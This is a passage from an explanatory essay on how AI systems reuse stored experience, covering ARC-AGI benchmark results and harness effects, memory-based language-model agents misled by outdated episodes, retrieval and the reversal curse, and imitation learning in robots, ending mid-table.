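Before Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol held the record on the games at 7.8%. Opus 5 also solved five games that no earlier model had solved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

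Scores have risen further since October. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 under the conditions ARC Prize uses to compare companies. On ARC-AGI-2, four teams in ARC Prize's annual competition passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, compared with 24% for the best team a year earlier. Chen's system ran without internet access and used open-source AI, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

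ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people without special training solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

### Why Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

A harness is the software that shows a model the state of a game and sends the model's moves to the game. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense older parts of a long conversation (OpenAI calls this compaction).

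The best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, at the highest reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, the best score was 99.9%, at a lower effort setting. The Standard harness scored 54.8% at that setting, so the harness alone made a difference of 45 points.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes how ARC Prize's harness discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol lost its earlier observations during the test. With reasoning retained and compaction turned on, the model scored 38.3% by OpenAI's count. A player who forgets the reasons for earlier moves has to work them out again or trust incomplete notes, and the results for Astra fit this explanation. When ARC Prize compared runs in which both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning setting, those with the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and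 took less than a third of the time.

However, retained reasoning may not be the main cause. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. If that setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the gain must come from a better record of the game so far.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same conditions, but its scores also depend on how well a model takes notes. The Provider Adapter is closer to the way customers can use the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that a company did not develop for the test and offers to all its customers. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different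 harnesses. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra coped better with unfamiliar games when the extra memory in the Provider Adapter kept more of what had happened in the game in progress. This does not contradict Chollet, whose objection concerns experience from before the task, but it counts against the broader idea that relying on stored cases makes a system worse at handling novelty.

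### Seeing Breakout in an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs and the models' written reasoning to find out why the models failed, which scores alone don't show. Researchers wrote out a correct strategy for each game and had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. A person then checked the findings.

Both models repeatedly mistook new games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. In a game where the player must match combinations of keys, GPT-5.5 believed it was playing Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. In another, where the player must turn a bucket and dip it in paint, it settled on theories about falling sand and flooding. ARC Prize found that the models chose their moves based on these analogies and wasted actions testing controls the games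 did not have.

As premises 3 and 4 describe, a superficial resemblance led the model to the wrong stored case, which it applied without correcting it. This is more direct evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the case appears by name in the model's reasoning.

More often than they drew false analogies, the models correctly noticed what an action did but never turned the observation into a rule for winning. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one action turned the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, yet it never combined the two actions to reproduce the target picture. It failed because it could not build a rule, not because a stored case misled it, so this failure concerns only premise 4.

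A third failure came after Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite wrongly inferring that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept using a version of this rule and never recovered. It had in effect stored a bad case during the game, much as a case-based reasoner does when it retains an answer without revising it.

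Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. A system that merely applied its nearest stored case would not have moved between theories in this way.

The replays are limited evidence. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize used separate runs that encouraged it to describe its thinking, and those instructions may have prompted comparisons with known games. The published analysis doesn't include counts of each failure or a matching record of people's thoughts. People probably also think of Tetris when they see falling blocks, but how quickly they drop the idea when it doesn't work matters more.

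Later models have far surpassed both of these. Astra's notes contain a shorthand for the objects in each game and the order in which to move them, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When ARC Prize let it write and run code in another harness, it built a separate program for each game, and in a maze with guards it compared its predictions with what happened next. Such checks can reveal that a model has mistaken a new game for a familiar one, such as Breakout.

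### Was Chollet's prediction wrong?

One explanation for the rise in scores is that language models can form new rules. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This refutes ARC Prize's forecast, made before it launched the games, that models would need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. ARC Prize now reports that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

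Chollet's prediction about language models is harder to judge, because he exempted systems that search for a solution. He did not invent this exemption for o3, since he had long recommended combining neural networks with search. But if every success counts as evidence of search, as o3's did, no score could prove him wrong. His prediction is testable only if "search" means something an experimenter can switch off.

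The games aren't a clean test of this either. Astra's 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" doesn't show that it needs no search, because it still made many moves in each game and saw the result of each one, which is a way of trying out ideas.

### Search while solving

A second explanation is that later systems can propose a rule, test it and try again, whereas GPT-4o usually wrote its answer straight away. ARC puzzles suit this method because a system can check its proposals against the solved pairs. Suppose a model proposes the right rule in only 10% of attempts, and wrong rules almost never reproduce all the solved pairs. After 20 independent attempts, it will have found the right rule with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The stored procedures are the same as before, but the system can now reject those that don't fit.

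ARC Prize (2025) calls such repeated improvement a "refinement loop" and treats it as the year's main advance. The best evidence from a single model is o3's rise from 75.7% to 87.5% with extra computation, because only the amount of computation per puzzle changed.

Some systems search without having learned from past cases. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that looks for short rules to explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. But it relies on pattern detectors that its designers wrote by hand, and its score is far below the best. Search evidently needs good proposals, and language models probably get them from training.

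Other systems change their weights while solving. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the public training puzzles and on the solved example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on, with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The network was small and was not trained on web text, so its score cannot come from a vast store of human writing.

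### Practice on similar tasks

The third explanation is that developers trained their models on similar tasks. OpenAI did so openly with o3, and ARC Prize publishes the training puzzles for that purpose. Later models also show signs of such training. Language models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of an ARC Prize post, reports that some models used the right colours in their reasoning although nobody had told them which digit stood for which colour. They must have learned this from ARC data.

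Hidden test puzzles can still resemble the puzzles a model was trained on. ARC Prize (2026) argues that nobody can memorise the games because it keeps some of them hidden. That protects against contamination, but a developer can create thousands of games in the same style and train a model on them. Vakde notes that the public training set for the first version of the benchmark contains every concept used in the evaluation puzzles. A model could therefore learn these concepts in advance and only have to select and combine them. This takes more than copying, but less than Chollet's puzzles were supposed to require.

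The uneven scores across versions also fit this explanation. The table below is from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

High scores on the grid puzzles should carry over to the games better than this if they reflect a general ability to work out new rules. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, and the harness may account for part of the gap, since GPT-6.2's 100% came from the Provider Adapter. Low scores are also expected at first because ARC Prize designs each version to go beyond what current models can do.

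The ability would still have some value if it came from practice. The models that Xie and colleagues trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles could solve new puzzles of that kind, but failed on versions in which knights lie. A model trained on many ARC-style games might likewise have a real method for discovering rules that works only on games in that style.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

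The jump in ARC scores from GPT-4o to o3 does not show how much of the gain came from longer reasoning and how much from training on ARC puzzles, because o3 introduced longer reasoning and OpenAI also reported training it on the puzzles. An experimenter would need to change one factor at a time. One experiment would test a current model with its reasoning switched off, allowing one immediate answer to each new grid puzzle. Another would leave reasoning on but retrain the model without ARC puzzles or imitations of them.

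| If the main cause is ... | Immediate answers | No similar tasks in training |
|---|---|---|
| An ability to form new rules that Chollet denied | High score | High score |
| Search while solving | Low score | High score |
| Practice on similar tasks | High score | Low score |

Low scores in both experiments, which seem the most likely result for o3, would suggest that the systems need search and practice together. Only a developer could run the second experiment on a commercial model, but outside researchers could try it on a small open model.

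They could also approximate it by changing the format, for example by applying the same rules to hexagonal cells or sequences of sounds. They would need to test people on both formats to check that the difficulty had not changed. A model that had learned only the style of ARC puzzles should lose far more accuracy than people do. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will provide another new format, but its tasks are meant to require original ideas, so a low score could reflect either the new format or the greater difficulty.

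## Systems that look up past episodes while they run

Claude Opus 4.7 carried a wrong idea from one level of an ARC-AGI-3 game into the next. An agent (a language model that acts in an environment step by step) can do the same between separate tasks if it keeps records of them in an external memory. But such a memory also lets the agent gain experience without changing its weights.

### Storing, retrieving and acting

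The memory is a list of pairs (q, e), where q is a task and e is its execution, meaning the text, code or actions that the agent produced. When a new task arrives, most agents of this kind go through four steps:

1. An encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts the task into a vector. The system compares this with the vectors of all the stored tasks.
2. The system copies the most similar pairs into the model's context as worked examples.
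3. The model reads the examples and the new task, and produces an execution.
4. The system decides whether to store the new pair and whether to delete any old ones.

This is close to the retrieve, reuse, revise and retain cycle of case-based reasoning, but many agents skip the revision. Any adaptation has to happen in step 3, but nothing in the program ensures that it does.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) varied what three agents stored in step 4. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about medical records, another predicted a safe path for a self-driving car, and a third identified attacks on networks of internet-connected devices. All three used GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments and started with 100 or 180 stored records. The table shows the agents' success rates.

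| What the agent adds to its memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every execution | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Executions that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Executions that agree with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing new in all three settings, although for network attacks the difference was only 3 cases out of 1,200. Strict selection did best in all three, but it relied on an answer key, which stood in for a human reviewer, and few deployed agents have one. When a language model selected what to store, the driving agent performed worse than with its original memory.

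Xiong and colleagues explain these results by what they call experience-following. The more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This correlation is weak evidence for premise 1, that the system reapplies stored cases, because similar tasks usually have similar right answers. Their experiment with the driving agent is more convincing. They retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored executions with correct ones, and a gap in success appeared at once.

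Errors can spread through such a memory. Suppose an agent copies the retrieved record on half of its tasks and works out the other half itself, getting 40% of those right. If every record is correct, it solves 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of its tasks. If it stores everything, only 70% of the new records are correct, and once these fill the memory, its success rate drops to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%. Success falls to 47.5% in the next round and eventually approaches 40%, which the agent could have achieved with no memory. If it stores only correct executions, success stays at 70%, or rises because a larger store contains closer matches.

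Xiong and colleagues also raised accuracy on medical records from 38.9% to 42.7% by deleting any stored record that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results. When they also deleted records that the agent rarely retrieved, accuracy was 42.9% with 248 records in memory instead of 1,012. These figures again relied on the answer key. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

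They also tested a distribution shift by grouping similar medical and driving tasks into three clusters and presenting one cluster after another, while the agents kept adding and deleting records. Performance was generally close to that with the tasks in mixed order, and the driving agent with strict selection did slightly better. This counts against the claim that a memory-based agent must fail when its tasks change. However, this was a covariate shift, so the old answers stayed correct, and the agents could soon store correct examples from each new cluster.

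### Past successes in an outdated syntax

The invoicing assistant's problem was harder because its old tickets named a command that no longer existed. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a very similar case in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the fridge. The agent reads a description of its surroundings, issues a command and reads the result, for up to 30 steps.

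The memory held 252 successful episodes, and the agent received the ten most similar for each of 134 test tasks. These episodes followed an older specification of the commands. The plan in each episode was still sound, but some of its commands no longer worked. For example, an episode might contain "put apple in fridge" where the simulator now expects "move apple to fridge".

Li and colleagues tested two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters. Every condition also included one worked example written by a person.

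| Retrieved episodes | Average length in tokens | Success, 14B | Success, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Old episodes, unchanged | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Old episodes, shortened | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Old episodes with updated commands | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |

The 14B model solved 97 of the 134 tasks without the old episodes, but only 27 when it received these records of past successes. The tasks and the simulator were the same in both conditions, so the memory caused the loss. This is severe negative transfer.

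Li and colleagues used fixed rules to replace old forms of commands with current ones, which changed only 19 of 877 lines (about 2%). The 14B model then solved 110 tasks. The text stayed almost the same length, so its length had not caused the earlier failures. Shortening the episodes without updating them recovered only 3 points.

The old lines could do so much damage because one unusable command can make a whole task fail. In the first section's example, a renamed command that affected 3% of questions could lower the score by at most three points, because the questions were independent. But a command that makes up 2% of the lines in an episode may be necessary in nearly every episode.

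Telling the model about the current interface was not enough. Li and colleagues built a fuller procedure that removes outdated instructions, shortens the episodes, updates the commands and puts a note about the current interface at the top. The 14B model scored 81.3% with the full procedure but only 51.5% without the command updates, even though the note and the other steps were still in place. The model often followed the examples instead of the instruction, much as GPT-4 had trouble adding in base 9 when the prompt only named the base.

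The search returned episodes with suitable plans, so premise 3 does not explain this failure. The model failed at step 3 because it reused old commands without adapting them, as premise 4 describes. But premise 4 was less true of stronger models. The old episodes lowered success by 18 points for the 72B model, compared with 52 for the 14B model. They lowered the success of GPT-5.4-mini from 78.4% to 59.7%, though with memory it could solve 13 tasks that it had failed without memory.

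With fresh memories in the current syntax and no rewriting, the 14B model solved 79.9% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% without memory. In ScienceWorld, a similar simulation of school science experiments, fresh memories raised success from 25.5% to 38.3%.

The evidence that old episodes do harm is much stronger than the evidence that updated ones help. Updating the commands in full episodes gave the 14B model only 13 more successes than having no memory. The fuller procedure gave it 12 more, which was not statistically significant. The 72B model's gain was smaller but significant. The repair also depended on people who knew which commands had changed. It leaves commands without a rule unchanged, and Li and colleagues did not test whether an agent could work out the rules itself.

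### Similar tasks with opposite goals

A search may also return an episode whose plan is wrong for the current task. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a living thing in ScienceWorld. Its memory returned a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, and the agent followed it word for word. It scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task.

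This is a clear case of premise 3, since two tasks with opposite goals can share almost all their words. *STRATA* addresses this by linking opposites in memory, so that a search returns a warning along with the correct procedure. Links generated by a rule raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 96.7. In three tasks designed as traps, the search returned the warning every time, but success still depended on whether the model acted on it.

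An agent's own notes can mislead it when a fact they record changes between tasks. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows three runs of Claude Opus 5 on a game with mirrored controls. The action that brought two markers together in level 4 had the reverse effect in level 5 and its original effect in level 6. In all three runs, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5. In one run, it corrected the stored direction and carried the correction into level 6. The correction was wrong there, so the agent had to restore the original. In the other two runs, the agent kept the method but rewrote its program to take the direction as an input each time.

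The record of level 4 could not have shown that the direction would change. In their survey of agent memory, *From Storage to Experience*, Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign, because it can remain just as relevant in meaning. A record's age may therefore matter as much as its similarity to the current situation. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), cites a test in which agents averaged well under 40% at keeping their memories consistent with a world that changed through a series of updates.

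Experience from a different environment can help or hurt an agent. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), memories from each of three other environments improved an agent's success on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. Memories from other environments lowered its success in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. The experiment does not show which parts of the memories helped or hurt.

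### Searching when the object names change

Most of these experiments measure the search and the agent's actions together. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (Krishnan, 2025) tests only the search, so it tests premise 3 more directly. An agent that has to clean a salt shaker and put it in a drawer should be able to find an episode about cleaning an apple and putting it in a cabinet, because the procedure is the same.

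The store contained 78 ALFWorld episodes. Eighteen queries involved objects that appeared in those episodes, and another 18 involved objects that did not. Each search returned five episodes, and GPT-5 judged which of them were relevant. The score, mean average precision, is higher when relevant results rank nearer the top. For example, if two of the five results are relevant and they rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, which averages to 0.75. If they rank second and fifth, the average is 0.45.

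| What the search compares | Familiar objects | New objects | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (the standard BM25 method) | 0.815 | 0.469 | 42% |
| Vectors of the actions | 0.756 | 0.488 | 35% |
| Vectors of the actions and task details | 0.794 | 0.565 | 29% |
| Vectors of summaries without object names | 0.754 | 0.671 | 11% |

GPT-5 wrote the summaries by restating each episode as a general procedure, such as finding an item, heating it and storing it. The summaries gave the worst results on familiar objects and the best on new ones. Removing an irrelevant feature from the comparison made the similarity measure more robust, as it did with the serial numbers in the earlier example of nearest-neighbour search.

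Krishnan attributes the larger drops partly to the encoder, which averages the vectors of the individual words. As a result, heating an apple and then storing it gets a vector much like the one for storing it and then heating it. The encoder takes each word's position into account before averaging, so some information about order survives, but Krishnan argues that it is too little to tell procedures apart.

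The size of the drops is uncertain. Each group had only 18 queries, and the store contained fewer relevant episodes for the new objects, which would lower the scores by itself. Krishnan built a second test with 336 episodes to correct this imbalance, and vectors of the actions and surroundings scored 0.79. But all 40 queries in that test were unfamiliar, so it can't measure a drop from familiar ones. GPT-5's judgements also agreed poorly with people's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

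### Full records or short lessons

Summaries seem a good way to handle both outdated commands and new object names, because they leave out the details most likely to change, but they help only if the agent uses them. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering retrieved memories and measuring whether the agents' success changed. They studied four memory systems with a range of language models, on tasks including web browsing, household simulations and question answering.

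When the researchers emptied the full records of past episodes or replaced them with irrelevant ones, success dropped sharply on most tasks. Changing the short lessons drawn from those episodes usually made little difference. One system, ReasoningBank, supplies only lessons. Removing them lowered its success on web tasks, but replacing their content with meaningless symbols had almost no effect.

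Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They give three reasons: many lessons are too vague to guide a particular action, models rely more on the immediate situation than on retrieved text, and on some tasks the model can already succeed without help.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) seems at first to have found the opposite. When coding agents used memories from other kinds of programming task, more abstract memories helped more. In one example, an agent given a full record copied its exact commands, which were incompatible with the new project and caused errors. One abstract memory in the same study was a general lesson to read the project's evaluation code before trying to improve a model.

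These findings are compatible if full records simply influence an agent's actions more strongly. A record that specifies every command helps when the commands still work and harms when they don't, whereas vague advice has little effect in either case. *STRATA* similarly concludes that concrete procedures both transfer strongly and are dangerous because an agent can execute them. The old ALFWorld episodes fit this account, since they did great harm before the update and probably some good after it.

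One way to get the benefits of both full episodes and general skills is to use full episodes only where their commands are valid. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that spans ten environments, including household simulations, online shops and databases. For each task, the system retrieves full episodes only from the same environment. It adds general skills, which may come from other environments and are drawn from groups of episodes that share a workflow.

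With GPT-4o-mini, average performance was 28.8% without memory, 39.2% with retrieved episodes alone and 44.1% with LifeMem. As later environments filled the store, performance on earlier ones fell by about 7% in relative terms with retrieved episodes alone, but rose by about 6% with LifeMem. There was also some negative transfer that the averages don't show. On web browsing, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.1% without memory and about 34% with either kind of memory.

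### Training an agent to use its memory

Most of these studies used language models that had not been trained to use retrieved episodes. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training helps. It split the task types in ALFWorld into an easier group for training and a harder group used only for testing. For example, an agent might be trained to clean objects and then tested on heating one. The table shows the success of Ministral 3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model.

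| Method | Familiar task types | New task types |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without training | 54.8% | 47.5% |
| Training without retrieval | 98.6% | 34.4% |
| Training without retrieval, then retrieval in the test | 97.3% | 67.2% |
| Training with retrieval | 97.3% | 88.5% |

The agent that relied on its weights alone did almost perfectly on familiar types of task but failed on nearly two thirds of the new ones. The new types were harder, so the drop is not entirely due to brittleness. But the agent that trained with retrieved episodes solved 88.5% of the new tasks and did about as well as the first agent on familiar ones. During training, it could learn to apply an episode in its context instead of only learning the solutions. Three other models showed similar gains on ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, three of the four models improved on new tasks.

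The comparison favours retrieval in one respect, because the store contained expert episodes of the new task types, which the agent without retrieval never saw. Before any training, Ministral solved none of the new ALFWorld tasks without memory, 11.5% with two retrieved episodes of familiar task types and 47.0% with two of the new types. Episodes closer to the task were far more useful, which supports premise 2.

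The trained agent still did well when the store held only five episodes for each new task type, or when another language model had produced the episodes. Ferraz and colleagues also gave it records of its own first attempts at the same tasks. All 61 ALFWorld attempts had failed, yet these records substantially improved its second attempts. An agent that only copied its nearest case would have failed again in the same way, so the improvement is evidence against premise 4. The records may have helped partly by including where things were in the room. In ScienceWorld, similar records made the results worse.

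### Knowing a fact in only one direction

External memory can also make up for a weakness in what models learn during training. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, in which a language model trained on a statement in one direction often cannot answer a question in the other. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but may fail to answer "Who taught Aristotle?" If the sentence is in its context, the model answers both questions easily.

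*Latent learning* treats this as one example of the broader problem that models mostly use what they have learned only when a task cues it. The name comes from experiments in the 1920s in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored food and water in a maze, but ran straight to whichever they later needed.

To test the idea, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities, using 20 relations that each had a reverse. The training data contained 20,000 forward facts and the reverses of 19,800 of them, which left 200 reverses for the test. One eighth of the training sequences showed a fact and its reverse together, so the model could learn how the two directions relate.

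The ordinary transformer recalled the forward facts and could reverse a fact that was in its context, but it scored close to zero on the 200 missing reverses. This differs from premise 4 because the model had a rule for reversing facts but could not apply it to facts stored in its weights.

The researchers then gave another transformer a memory that placed the relevant training sequence in its context, along with several irrelevant ones. This model answered the missing reverses very well. Irrelevant sequences alone did not help much, so the benefit came from the relevant one. The model also needed practice in using its context. When the researchers left out the training sequences that showed both directions together, accuracy on the missing reverses was only about 12%, even with the relevant sequence in context.

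They found the same contrast in a task with thousands of invented codes. The ordinary model could recite a code's definition, and could use the code when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it could not encode a message with symbols it had seen only in the definition. Retrieval solved this problem as well.

Stored episodes therefore improved generalisation here, contrary to the argument that memory causes brittleness. The main caveat is that the experimenters used oracle retrieval, which guaranteed that a relevant sequence was always among those retrieved. A real search might miss it. Each entity appeared in about 40 forward facts on average, so even a search for the right name would return dozens of candidates. The researchers acknowledge that they sidestepped this problem.

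The gains were also smaller in more complicated settings. In a maze, agents with retrieval were better at reaching objects that had never been a goal in that maze, but they still failed often. On a set of facts in more natural language, the ordinary model could often infer missing facts from associations, for example that eagles have wings because other birds do. Retrieval helped more when the researchers weakened these associations, but the benefit was still limited.

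### Giving a language model a different store

An older experiment tested retrieval with a real search instead of an oracle. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, combined a language model with a nearest-neighbour search. The store has an entry for every token in a collection of text. Each entry pairs the token with the model's representation of the words before it. To predict the next token after a new passage x, the system finds the stored passages with the most similar representations and lets their next tokens vote, with closer passages counting for more. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

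p(y|x) = λ p_store(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_model(y|x)

Here y is a possible next token and λ is the weight given to the store. If the store gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the model gives it 0.1, the mixed probability is 0.225 when λ is 0.25 and 0.425 when λ is 0.65.

Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on books that were in neither the training data nor the store. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

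| Training data | Store | Perplexity on books |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | None | 34.84 |
| Wikipedia | Other books | 20.47 |
| Books | None | 11.89 |

Adding a store of other books lowered the perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47 without changing any weights. This closed about half of the gap to a model trained on books, measured by the average log-probability of the correct token. The best value of λ was 0.65 for the new domain, compared with 0.25 for text like the training data, so the system did better by relying more on stored cases when its weights were less suited to the text.

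The result supports the idea behind premise 2, that nearby cases are the useful ones. It also shows that, with external memory, a developer who knows the domain has changed can supply new cases instead of training a new model. The similarity measure, which the model had learned from Wikipedia, still worked well enough on books to find helpful passages.

A language model can get better at predicting the next word without getting better at reasoning. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tests language models that look up stored examples while they run, on a wide range of tasks. The models did well when recognising patterns in the input was enough to determine the answer, but struggled when they had to combine several pieces of information to reach a new conclusion. They often failed even when the experimenters ensured perfect retrieval.

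The way these models use their store probably contributes to the problem. A nearest-neighbour language model adds up votes for the next token without taking the retrieved passages as input. If one passage names an author's birthplace and another names the country that contains it, adding up votes does not combine the two facts. An agent with both passages in its context may be able to infer the author's country of birth.

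## Robots that repeat demonstrated actions

In *imitation learning*, a person shows a robot how to do a task, often by steering its arm remotely. A network then learns to predict the person's actions from the robot's camera and joint-sensor recordings. This learned mapping from observations to actions is called a *policy*. Each recorded moment is a stored case pairing a situation with an action. Like the household agents in the last section, a robot affects its own later inputs. If it reaches a centimetre too far left, its next camera image may show a scene that no demonstration contains.

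### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose the task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (no problem) and 1 (complete failure). In the states that the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε_t at step t, and the average of these probabilities is ε. Until its first mistake, the robot is in states that the expert would also reach, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. In the worst case, every step from then on fails, which costs at most T. Adding this up over all steps gives

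extra cost ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T²ε

With an error rate of 0.1%, a 100-step task could have up to 10 more failed steps than the expert's attempt, and a 200-step task up to 40. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The robot causes this covariate shift itself by visiting states that the expert avoided. Its error rate can jump after the first mistake, whereas errors in the long sums discussed earlier came at a constant rate.

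The formula assumes nothing about what the policy does outside the demonstrated states, so it counts every step there as a failure. A policy that could return to those states would lose only a few steps per mistake. Errors therefore compound severely only if premise 4 holds, that the system has neither a rule nor adaptation to fall back on.

### Collecting corrections

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

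1. The expert performs the task, and the researchers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy and records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The researchers add the new pairs to the old data, retrain the policy on everything and return to step 2.

The improvement comes from measuring ε in the states that the robot itself visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Now imagine an attempt that the expert controls throughout, and hand the steps to the robot one at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the probability of a wrong action at that step, so handing over all T steps gives

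extra cost ≤ uTε

If recovering from a mistake takes u = 3 steps, an error rate of 0.1% adds at most 0.3 failed steps to a 100-step task and 0.6 to a 200-step task. The growth is linear as long as u stays small. But if the robot knocks a glass off the table, even the expert can't recover, so u may be as large as the task length T, and the growth becomes quadratic again. The error rate may also be higher than before, because the policy has to handle a wider range of states.

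DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. It makes the system more robust by adding stored cases where the system needs them. But an expert has to label what the robot does during training, so many developers rely on ordinary demonstrations alone.

### Replaying the nearest demonstration

A *diffusion policy* is a diffusion model that uses camera images to generate a short sequence of robot actions. Developers typically train a policy with over 100 million parameters on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* that such a policy works as a lookup table, finding the training image closest to the robot's current camera image and replaying the actions that went with it.

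They trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup with a real robot arm, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in a different place each time. They then compared the robot's path with the training paths, using the score

similarity = 1 − (distance to the closest training path) / (distance between the two closest training paths)

If those two paths are 4 cm apart and the robot stays within 0.2 cm of one, the score is 0.95. A path halfway between them scores 0.5.

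The score was close to 1 when the cup was in a familiar place. When the cup was between familiar places, the robot still closely followed one of the neighbouring training paths instead of blending them. The policy replayed a training sequence even when He and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog. When the images were unfamiliar, it tended to replay the same one or two sequences.

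Replaying demonstrated actions can work well if the demonstrations are close together. For example, if the demonstrated cup positions form a grid with 4 cm spacing, a cup anywhere in the grid is at most about 2.8 cm from one of them, and a gripper with 3 cm to spare on each side can still close around it. The robot also observes the scene again after each short sequence, so it can switch to a demonstration that matches better.

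To test the idea further, He and colleagues built an actual lookup table. A small network turned the two camera images into a vector, and the robot replayed the actions stored with the most similar vector in the table. If no stored vector was similar enough, the system reported that the scene was unfamiliar. A third policy compared the images pixel by pixel. The altered scenes contained unfamiliar objects, changed lighting or unrelated pictures.

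| Policy | Familiar grasps completed | Right stored sequence in seven altered scenes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
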